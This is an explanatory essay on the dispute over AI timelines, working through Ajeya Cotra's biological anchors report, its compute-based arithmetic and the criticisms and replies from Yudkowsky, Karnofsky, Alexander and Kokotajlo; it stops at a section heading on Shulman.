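# AI timelines: the dispute between biology-based estimates and shorter forecasts, and what evidence could settle it

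## What the forecasters disagree about

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually close to that of humans. No settled theory gives the date, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and often quotes only the median, the year by which AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. Short timelines put the median within about a decade, while long ones put it several decades away.

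The best-known long forecast of the early 2020s is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report usually called Bio Anchors. Ajeya Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and is now called Coefficient Giving. She used the brain and evolution as guides to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much. She put the chance of transformative AI at roughly 10% by 2031, 50% by about 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

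Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that such calculations carry almost no information about timing, and that AI would probably come sooner. He declined to name a year because he thought doing so was bad for clear thinking, and he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He admitted only that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, took him to mean somewhere between 2025 and 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed to an even-odds bet on 2030 that Yudkowsky had made, half-jokingly, with the economist Bryan Caplan.

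Most of the argument is in a handful of texts. Cotra posted her draft in September 2020. Yudkowsky's dialogue, in which he debates imagined versions of earlier forecasters and of Open Philanthropy, appeared in December 2021, and Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* followed the same month. Alexander (2022) reviewed both sides in *Biological Anchors* and barely changed his view, since Cotra's distribution was close to what he already believed. In December 2025 Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He alleged that a thirty-year median had steered the foundation's grants and publicity, and asked insiders for evidence that he was wrong. Alexander (2026) reassessed the forecast that February in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by which time he thought the live estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. *Contra Alexander's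 Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) then sided with Yudkowsky.

Cotra presented the 2052 median as provisional. *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the work, warned that the estimates were still in flux, and the draft itself carries a notice that it does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) restated the 2020 result more loosely, as about a 15% probability by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Both medians appear in the debate, and the difference between them does not matter to the dispute.

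### Computation and medians

The forecasters measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, while total FLOP measures the size of a job. Alexander uses a Japanese supercomputer as his yardstick. It does about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. At full speed, the supercomputer would have taken 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ seconds to train it, a little under twelve days.

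To produce a model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. This process is called training, and running the finished model takes far less computation. Medium-sized computers can run GPT-3, but Alexander writes that training it on them would have taken tens to hundreds of years. Older forecasters tended to ask when computers would be fast enough to run something like a brain, while Cotra asked when anyone could afford to train one, which costs much more.

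Estimates of this sort are crude, and people state their errors in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra's lowest and highest biological figures for training, as Alexander gives them, are 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude apart. Exponential growth in available compute makes this gap somewhat less serious, because an error that multiplies the requirement only adds years to the date. If the compute a developer can afford grows tenfold every three years, an estimate ten times too high puts the date three years late, and one a thousand times too high puts it nine years late. The choice of figure still matters a good deal, since seventeen orders of magnitude would come to fifty-one years at that pace.

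A median gives only a small part of a forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a guide to Cotra's draft called *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), which lists her probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. That averages about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, so no single year was at all likely, including the median year. More than a fifth of the probability lay after 2100. The distribution is also lopsided, with twenty-one years between the 10% point and the median, and at least forty-eight between the median and the 90% point, which falls after 2100.

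Quoting medians can make two people look further apart than they are. Someone whose median is 2036 gives even odds of transformative AI by then, where Cotra gave about 15%. If it does arrive by 2036, that will be evidence for the bolder forecast by a little over three to one, which is substantial but not decisive. Yudkowsky does not accept the small early probability as a defence. In a 2025 post, he compares it to an expert in an expensive suit on a sinking steamship who stands up, just as a few passengers begin to move towards the lifeboats, and puts the odds of the ship going down as soon as next week at one in ten. He objects to the effect such a number has on the people who hear it, and a well-spread distribution does not address that objection.

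### Three questions in one argument

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy challenges him on an inconsistency. If the biological calculation does not provide even a loose upper limit on the compute that AI will need, the character asks, how can he also say that its date is predictably too late? Yudkowsky concedes that the objection is partly fair and splits his claim in two. The first claim is that the biological method, on its own terms, would reveal very little about when AI arrives. The second, which he bases on his own picture of the field, is that Cotra's dates happen to be too late.

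Besides the date and the method, the dialogue raises the question of whether anyone can time an event like this at all. Yudkowsky thinks almost nobody can until about two years beforehand, and often not even then. People foresaw nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. A person could have had good reason to worry about an eventual pandemic without being able to say, even in October 2019, that one would start in November. He counts the eventual arrival of human-level AI as one of the rare predictable facts about the future, and he advises having plans that would work with two years of warning or less.

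Answering one of these questions leaves the others mostly open, because a worthless method can hit the right year by luck and a single bad input can make a good method miss. But if nobody can time such an event, Yudkowsky has to justify his own sense that Cotra's dates are too late. He replies that anyone who makes plans is acting on some probability distribution, whether they like it or not. His own is intuitive, and he does not expect it to be very good. He therefore applies his scepticism to himself as well, which seems coherent but leaves other people with nothing to check. Alexander wondered in 2022 whether he was supposed to update towards "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it".

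Forecasters who accept the biology-based method can still disagree about dates. Karnofsky called Bio Anchors the biggest input to his own view, apart from his trust in other people's judgement, and had a median of about 2060. He also knew several people who used the same analysis and reached medians of fifteen years or less. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, kept Cotra's method but changed the inputs, and found that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period.

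Cotra's method has two separable parts: a framework in which affordable compute rises until it meets a requirement, and the use of biology to guess that requirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with short timelines, has praised Cotra's model, according to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, but he replaces the biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute needed.

In the 2026 exchange, Alexander and his critic both treat a date in the 2050s as refuted, but they disagree about the method. Alexander thinks that most of the reasoning held up and that the error came from badly estimated inputs, especially one. The critic thinks that a forecast should be judged by its accuracy, and that averaging several guesses does not help when the process that produced them has no connection to the subject.

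People can doubt that anyone knows the timing and still disagree with Yudkowsky about compute-based forecasts. One researcher who replied to his 2025 post said of the date that "nobody knows", but in the same comment defended forecasting from compute as the worst approach except for all the others that people have tried. The researcher also agreed with him that Cotra's timelines had been too long. Yudkowsky would accept that nobody knows the date but reject the defense of forecasting from compute.

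Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were closer in 2021 than the titles of their essays suggest. Karnofsky wrote that Bio Anchors contains no positive argument that someone who expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology should change their mind. His remaining case against short timelines was that he had seen no strong arguments for them, and that a claim so far from ordinary expectations carries a burden of proof. So much of their disagreement was about what to believe by default when the evidence is thin, and measurements of brains or computers don't bear directly on that.

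### Forecasts of different events

A date needs an event, and forecasters do not all have the same one in mind. Five of the events in circulation are these:

- **Transformative AI** is Cotra's event, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* gives the economic version: AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. At 25% a year the world economy would double in a little over three years.
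- **PASTA** is Karnofsky's term. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, uses it for AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.
- **AGI**, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional, though definitions vary and many writers never give one.
- **Powerful AI** is the phrase of the AI company Anthropic, which in March 2025 told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which requires intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.
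- **Automated Coder** is a milestone of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI passes it when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Some of these milestones concern what an AI system can do, while transformative AI in the economic sense concerns what happens to the world afterwards. Suppose two forecasters expect the same future. In 2029, the leading company would rather give up its programmers than its AI. In 2032, AI can do nearly any desk job. Power stations, factories, permits and habits take longer to change, and world output does not grow by 25% a year until 2041. If one forecaster gives a date for Automated Coder and the other gives a date for transformative AI, they will answer 2029 and 2041. A table of expert opinion would show them twelve years apart, even though they expect the same events at the same times.

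In the original dispute, too, the two sides were partly dating different events. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imagined Open Philanthropy gives 2050 as a date for AGI, but Cotra was forecasting transformative AI. Strictly, her calculation dates the year when some project could afford the compute to train a transformative model using the methods of 2020, with improvements at the usual pace. She expected the actual arrival date to differ from that year. In the near term, she wrote in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, a shortage of data or the need for testing and regulatory approval could delay AI after the compute became affordable. By about 2075, she thought, somebody would probably have found a different and cheaper way to build it.

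Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, however. Open Philanthropy has published two forecasts of human-level AI by 2100, Cotra's at about 80% and another at about 20%, with a note that they define human-level AI slightly differently. That slight difference cannot account for a fourfold gap in probability. Cotra's forecast came from an estimate of the compute needed to match a brain, and the other came from analogies with how past technologies developed.

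## How the biological anchors report arrives at a date

The date in Cotra's model is the first year when the best-funded project could buy enough FLOP to train a transformative model. Cotra starts with the total FLOP this training would take with 2020 methods, then lowers that requirement over time as methods improve. Meanwhile, the total FLOP the project could buy grows as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Nobody knows the requirement, so Cotra describes it with a very wide probability distribution, which she spent most of her time building.

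### From a brain to a training run

The calculation starts with the speed of the brain, which Cotra puts at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She relied on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, and her figure is in the middle of his main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith got the range by counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each one carries between 0.1 and 2 signals per second. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³, and multiplying the high ones gives a little over 10¹⁷.

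Cotra then assumes that engineers in 2020 would build something ten times less efficient than a brain, so her transformative model runs on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person would have in one second, though a computer can run through it faster or slower. The factor of ten is a judgement, with some support from Paul Christiano, one of her advisers. He briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions tend to use between ten and a thousand times as much energy.

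Cotra next estimated the model's number of parameters, because larger models need more training data. Neural networks in 2020 typically used 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter to process each input. Judging by how fast people talk, read and react, she thought a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. A model running on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3×10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

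She can now write down the cost of training:

training FLOP = F × H × K·Pᵅ

F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K·Pᵅ is the number of data points the model needs, and H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that go into each data point. Cotra estimated K and α from existing machine-learning results, and in a worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With 3×10¹⁴ parameters, those values give about 6×10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two for each parameter. A larger model needs more computation per subjective second and also more data, so making the model ten times larger increases the training computation about sixty times.

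Cotra's worked example concerns a much smaller model, one that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3×10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. She sets the horizon length at one hour, since people need hours of play to get good at a game. The formula gives about 6×10¹⁰ data points, each an hour long, and a total of 2×10²⁵ FLOP. (The draft prints 10¹¹ as the parameter count at this step, but its answer matches 3×10⁹.) That would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices, so she found it unsurprising that nobody had done it.

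### Horizon length

A language model trained to predict the next word gets feedback after every word, so its horizon length is about a second. A model that must work on a research project for a year before anyone can grade the result has a horizon length of a year. Training compute is proportional to horizon length, so the second model would need about thirty million times as much as the first. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered any value from one second to several years plausible.

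Cotra's case for a long horizon begins with how slowly neural networks learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players practise for a few years. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that researchers were unlikely to write such a good learning method by hand. So training would have to find a model that is itself a fast learner, a process called meta-learning. Evolution produced fast learners among animals by testing each candidate over a generation lasting months or years. Determining which of two similar models learns better might require experience on the same scale.

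She also gave several reasons why the horizon could be much shorter. People can reward a model for steps they expect to help later, as parents reward children for doing homework. Long chains of reasoning may break down into short steps that a model can learn separately. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones, or the long-range part of a skill may be simple enough to need few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota beat strong players with a horizon length of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty minutes. It won mostly because it was so good at fast fighting that its mediocre strategy did not matter.

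Real tasks mix timescales, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's toy models, some share of the training goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and more than four years if it is 20%. Cotra at first leaned towards thinking that skills with the longest timescales would account for most of the training compute, but she became very unsure as she worked on the report. Differing intuitions on this point seemed to her to explain much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to.

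Cotra divided the range into three bands. The short band runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium band from there to about a week and a half, and the long band up to 32 years. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about one year. Putting 32 seconds into the formula along with the other central values gives about 2×10³² FLOP. Cotra multiplied whole distributions instead of single values, and reported a lower median of 10³¹ FLOP for the short band.

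### The anchors and their weights

These three bands are the neural-network anchors, which rest on the speed of the brain. Cotra added three others that use different biological quantities.

The lifetime anchor starts with the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, which is 10⁹ seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought a machine would need about a thousand times as much, which made the median 10²⁷ FLOP. This was partly because existing models already required far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and because babies may be born with some understanding of faces, objects and language.

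She then lowered the probability that the anchors gave to cheap training runs. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, and she reasoned that if a transformative model were possible for that much or slightly more, some company would already have built one. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted the range from there to 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller discounts near the top. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others hardly changed.

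The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of one to 32 years, but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5×10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than through all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network that compact, and pointed out that if genome size really determined the cost of training, the video-game learner would have cost only a few million dollars and somebody should have built it by then. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of a network's training has to be long-horizon.

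| Anchor | Biological basis | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to 32 | 10²⁸ (10²⁷ before the markdown) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's speed; 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed; parameters equal to bytes in the genome | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's speed; 17 minutes to about 1.7 weeks per data point | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
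| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's speed; about 1.7 weeks to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor allows | None | No estimate | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements. She first estimated a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor's amount or less. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as a naive default, since it assumes that researchers find no shortcuts. She then weighted the anchors that require less computation one by one, giving the most to the medium horizon because she thought shortcuts might plausibly cut the requirement by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. The long-horizon anchor got the remaining 15 percentage points of the 80%.

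The last row assigns 10% to the possibility that no feasible amount of compute would be enough with 2020 methods. Cotra thought 25% was defensible but did not see how anyone could defend 50%. She argued that hardly any expert had seriously considered what a training run could do with almost twenty orders of magnitude more compute than anyone could afford, so few had grounds to be confident that it would fail. When she calculated dates, she treated this 10% as meaning no transformative AI this century. The model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 therefore cannot exceed 90%, however fast computers improve.

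The anchors together produce a distribution that spans more than twenty orders of magnitude, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes. Its median is around 10³⁵ FLOP.

### Why worms dominate the evolution anchor

To estimate the computation done over evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation all animals perform in a typical second. The first neurons appeared between 600 million and a billion years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. She based the computation on nematodes, tiny worms of which about 10²¹ are alive at any time. The best-studied species has around 7,500 synapses, and she assigned each worm 10⁴ FLOP per second. Together, the worms would perform 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

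The estimate can leave out animals with large brains because nematodes have done far more computation than humans over evolutionary history. A human brain does about 10¹¹ times as much computation as a nematode's, but there are also about 10¹¹ nematodes for every person, so the two totals are similar today. Seven billion people contribute 7×10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the nematodes. But humans have been this numerous for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history, whereas Cotra thought that the population of very small animals had probably stayed about the same throughout.

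Cotra thought evolution used computation inefficiently. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animals perform in a second, so if machines learned as inefficiently as evolution did, it should have been only about as capable as the first jellyfish-like creatures. Natural populations also grow as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

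*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms that the total leaves things out, along with their effects on the estimate. One criticism is that the total omits the environment in which animals evolved. Nuño Sempere estimated that simulating it would take between 5×10²⁷ and at least 4×10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹, while another writer proposed simulating the Earth molecule by molecule, at 10⁶⁰. Ege Erdil started from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and got 10⁴⁵ by assuming that it powered computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that limit with the efficiency of the human body, which lowered the figure to 2×10⁴⁰. Erdil also suggested adding up to six orders of magnitude because intelligence may rarely evolve, and we could only find ourselves on a planet where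 it did.

The candidate values for the evolution anchor thus range over about twenty orders of magnitude, but this has little effect on Cotra's median date. The anchor has a weight of 10% and already lies well above the middle of the distribution, so moving it further up doesn't change the median. Her median is much more sensitive to horizon length.

### What a project can afford

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the three inputs to the supply side of the model and gives Cotra's reasons for them.

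**Hardware.** Cotra estimated that a well-run project could buy about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. She forecast that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years from 2025. Prices had fallen more slowly than that from 2008 to 2018 but faster over a much longer period before, and she did not want to extrapolate from the slow decade to a future period several times as long. She trusted this forecast for the years up to about 2040 and warned that a hardware expert could easily change her mind.

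**Spending.** Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, which required spending to double about every six months until then. She expected the largest run in 2040 to cost about $100 billion, which implies a doubling every two years or a little more after 2025, and the model uses two and a half. The largest technology companies already held about $100 billion in cash and could borrow more, and she guessed that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as its final training run. In the long run she capped spending at 1% of the annual output of the largest national economy, citing the Manhattan and Apollo projects as precedents.

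**Algorithmic progress** reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained successive image-recognition systems until each one matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than the original, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving roughly every two to three years depending on the anchor, because many researchers had been working directly on that benchmark and nobody can work directly on reducing the compute needed for a transformative model that does not exist yet. She gave this input less attention than any other, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Epoch AI later used historical data to estimate a halving time of about nine months.

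### One anchor worked through to a date

Let B(t) be the largest training budget in year t, V(t) the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and R the training requirement with 2020 methods. G(t) is the gain from algorithmic progress since 2020, and h is the halving time in years. A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year when

B(t) × V(t) ≥ R ÷ G(t), where G(t) = 2^((t − 2020)/h)

For the medium-horizon anchor, R is 3×10³⁴. For simplicity, we assume that every two and a half years budgets double, prices halve and requirements halve. Cotra uses this rate for budgets and prices, and it lies within her range for requirements.

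| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4×10¹⁷ | 4×10²⁶ | 8×10³³ |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 6×10¹⁸ | 10²⁹ | 5×10³² |
| 2045 | $256 billion | 10²⁰ | 3×10³¹ | 3×10³¹ |

In 2025 the project has about one twenty-millionth of the compute it needs. The gap shrinks by a factor of eight every two and a half years, so it closes in 2045. The same arithmetic gives about 2027 for the median of the lifetime anchor and 2035 for the short-horizon anchor. It becomes unreliable for the anchors that require the most compute, because spending reaches its cap in the late 2040s and grows by only about 3% a year after that.

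Multiplying affordable compute by the algorithmic gain gives effective compute, which measures what a project can afford in terms of 2020 methods. In 2045 it is about 3×10³⁴ FLOP. The probability for that year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below this amount. That share includes most of the weight on the three anchors with the lowest compute requirements and half the weight on the medium horizon, for a total of a little under 50%. Cotra's own curve reaches 46% only in 2050. She gave each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress, and the round numbers used here evidently give dates a few years earlier than her full model does.

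Supply-side assumptions can move the date a long way even if the anchors stay the same. Hadshar put forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament into Cotra's model. The median forecasts of about thirty superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, implied that spending would double every 8.4 years and that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. With those inputs, the chance of affordable compute by 2050 fell to about 20%, and the median date moved to around 2090. Slower spending growth contributed most to this delay, though the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms.

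They did not believe the resulting dates either. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median probability was under 4%. The question defined transformative AI as causing a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. So most of their disagreement with Cotra must lie outside the three inputs, either in the requirement itself or in the step from affordable compute to a transformed economy.

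### What the output means

Cotra did not model that step. Her curve estimates when the necessary training run becomes affordable, so she expected it to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term and understate it later in the century. She also based the horizon bands on what 2020 methods could do, although she thought the tricks for shortening horizons were more likely to work by 2030 or 2040. A more accurate model, she wrote, would make short horizons more probable over time. Her decision to write off the remaining 10% for the whole century also lowers the curve's later probabilities.

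These corrections did not change Cotra's headline number. In her 2022 update, she recalled that the model's results had been close to her overall view in 2020, because other ways of thinking about timelines gave her little reason to move away from them. Karnofsky used the model more to set bounds than to pick a date, as he explained in his Cold Takes blog post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

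### Early dates from the same calculation

The formula can also give an early date. Someone confident in short horizons can keep all of Cotra's other inputs and expect affordable compute in the mid-2030s. A reviewer who commented beneath Cotra's announcement of the draft went further, arguing that the framework assumes almost nothing, since even someone who thinks data is the real obstacle can account for that by raising the compute requirement. The reviewer compared the framework to a climate model and thought everyone's timelines should come from some version of it, but wanted substantially more probability on smaller amounts of training compute.

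In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) argued for such a shift with a thought experiment. He imagines that in 2016 every computer becomes a trillion times faster, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that in reality used 10²³ FLOP, such as GPT-3 and AlphaStar, could then use 10³⁵. He asks how likely it is that transformative AI would appear by the end of 2020. This amounts to asking how much of the requirement distribution lies below 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's answer is about 50%, since 10³⁵ is roughly her median, and Kokotajlo's is 90%.

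He defends his answer by describing what people might build with that much compute:

- **OmegaStar** is a version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain. It trains on the 30,000 games in the Steam online store and also learns to predict text, images and video.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters. Many copies split tasks into smaller ones and check each other's work, and the best-performing arrangements of copies survive into the next round.
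- **Crystal Nights** reruns evolution in a virtual world. On Cotra's figures this needs 10⁴¹ FLOP, so it has to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo would try to get there by starting with large-brained land animals, making big brains cheap to maintain, and breeding directly for intelligence.
- **Skunkworks** automates engineering. It generates thousands of variations on a design, tests them in detailed simulations and repeats the process with the best.
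- **Neuromorph** fills in a rough brain scan with plausible detail and runs it for a simulated year, at about 10²⁵ FLOP. It then tries ten billion variations.

Kokotajlo thought that each of the five would probably produce something transformative within five years. He arrived at a combined probability of 99%, then lowered it to 90% out of caution and respect for people who disagreed. A reader's review under *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* praised him for starting with an amount of compute and asking what it could achieve. A forecaster who instead picks a technology and asks how much compute it needs can easily forget that the same compute might make something better possible. The anchors share that weakness because they estimate the compute needed for particular routes to transformative AI, while the date depends on whichever working route needs the least.

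However, the five projects could all fail for the same reason, for example if researchers in 2020 lacked a good way to train and test such systems rather than the compute to run them. Kokotajlo admitted that his argument was subjective and that, not being an AI scientist, he had probably overestimated some of the projects. His evidence is largely that he could not think of a believable way for all of them to fail.

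Kokotajlo calculated that raising the probability at 10³⁵ FLOP from 50% to 80%, while keeping Cotra's assumptions about hardware, spending and algorithms, makes the median about ten years earlier, at around 2040.

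## Whether the brain's use of computation says anything about AI's

Kokotajlo and Cotra disagree about how much compute a transformative model needs, but both think that a person can usefully estimate it. Yudkowsky does not. His main argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* runs roughly as follows:

1. The date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute it takes to build one at each level of knowledge.
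2. Only available compute follows a trend that anyone can plot. Nobody has a graph of the relevant knowledge, and people know almost nothing about how the requirement falls as knowledge grows.
3. Biology offers one measurement, the computation that evolution needed to produce intelligence, and evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's.
4. That measurement does not reveal how much compute engineers will need at any given level of knowledge.
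5. A biological figure therefore cannot fix the date, however carefully someone calculates it.

In symbols, let C(t) be the compute available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the compute that a builder with knowledge K would need. AI arrives in the first year when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

C rises over time, and R falls because people keep learning and rarely forget. If machine intelligence is possible, the two lines should cross eventually, but predicting when requires knowing the values of both. He illustrates this with a joke law that says the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

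Cotra's model includes all three factors on Yudkowsky's list, with algorithmic progress standing in for growing knowledge, so the dispute is about whether her anchors contain any information. He compares this kind of work to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

He writes that ignorance of any one factor invalidates the whole prediction, but this seems too strong, because ignorance comes in degrees. A value of R that is wrong by a factor of a thousand still gives a date within about a decade of the right one. *Simplified bio anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a condensed version of Cotra's argument, lists two assumptions that would supply such a rough value: compute is the main bottleneck, and AI labs are not much less efficient than nature at turning compute into intelligence. If both hold, labs could build human-level AI by the time they have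 as much compute as nature used.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's best-known objection to that second assumption is that if matching the brain's use of a resource were a sound way to forecast AI, it should work for energy as well as for computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AI will also need 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power, which they managed many decades ago. The method "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning also leads to an absurd conclusion.

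An obvious answer is that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. Neurons burn food to pump ions across their membranes, while chips push current through transistors. Yudkowsky replies that brains and computers will also use computation in completely different ways, and that people notice the difference for energy only because they know how both consume it. He expects that anyone who learned how brains and the first human-level AI compute would find comparing their computation just as futile. He thinks people who can predict which way more knowledge would change their view should change it now.

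In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says that he would in fact be interested in a power-based forecast if the world were different in these ways:

- There was a reasonable measure of power that excluded gratuitous waste and counted only the power doing useful computation.
- AI performance systematically improved as this kind of power use increased.
- AI systems were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use.
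- AI was only now succeeding at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered to evolution and which programmers had not managed to spell out as rules.
- AI seemed to have gained insect-like abilities at around the time it was using insect-like amounts of power.
- No clearly better measure had the same properties. (Computation is a better measure than power, he thinks, since the main use of extra power would be extra computation.)

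He implies that compute meets these conditions but does not go through each one. The evidence is good for some of them, since neural networks do improve fairly regularly with more training compute, and their successes in vision and speech came in the decade before he wrote. The condition about insects is much less certain, because it requires ranking animals and AI systems on a common scale. Yudkowsky uses a similar test against the other side. In the part of his dialogue set in 1988, he tells an imagined forecaster that if enough computation made intelligence easy to build, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the agility and vision of spiders.

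Karnofsky's answer succeeds against the general form of the objection. A resource comparison can be informative when more of the resource reliably brings more ability, which is true of compute but not of power in watts. But that relationship doesn't establish how much compute a machine needs to match a brain. Even if every tenfold increase in compute improved brains and neural networks by the same amount, machines could still need a thousand times more compute than brains for the same ability, or a thousand times less. Finding the gap takes a fair match between some animal and some machine, so the insect condition matters more than its place in the list suggests. The watt analogy does succeed against anyone who assumes that brains and machines need the same amount of compute for the same ability.

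Karnofsky gives a separate reason to think AI will not need far more computation than the brain. He finds it more plausible that scientists will use computation about as efficiently as the brain does than that they will match its energy efficiency, and he thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. A commenter objected that evolution and human research take different paths through the space of possible designs, so a forecaster has to show that the paths are similar enough for one to predict the other. Karnofsky answered that even when two processes differ greatly, it can be reasonable to guess that the second will need no more compute than the first. Jacob Cannell, a blogger who writes about brains and AI hardware, added that the paths are not independent, because researchers know about brains and deep learning partly reverse-engineers them.

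Those replies make a reasonable case for an upper limit on the compute requirement, but not for a median estimate. Even the upper limit depends on compute being the scarce input, which another commenter doubted. GPT-3 could learn from the enormous amount of text that people had already written, the commenter pointed out, whereas nobody knows what data or training environments would produce AGI. A defender of the anchors calculated that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build environments and collect data. The sceptic still had doubts, because data that captures the structure of a very hard task may be difficult to make at any price.

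### Shulman on compute and labour

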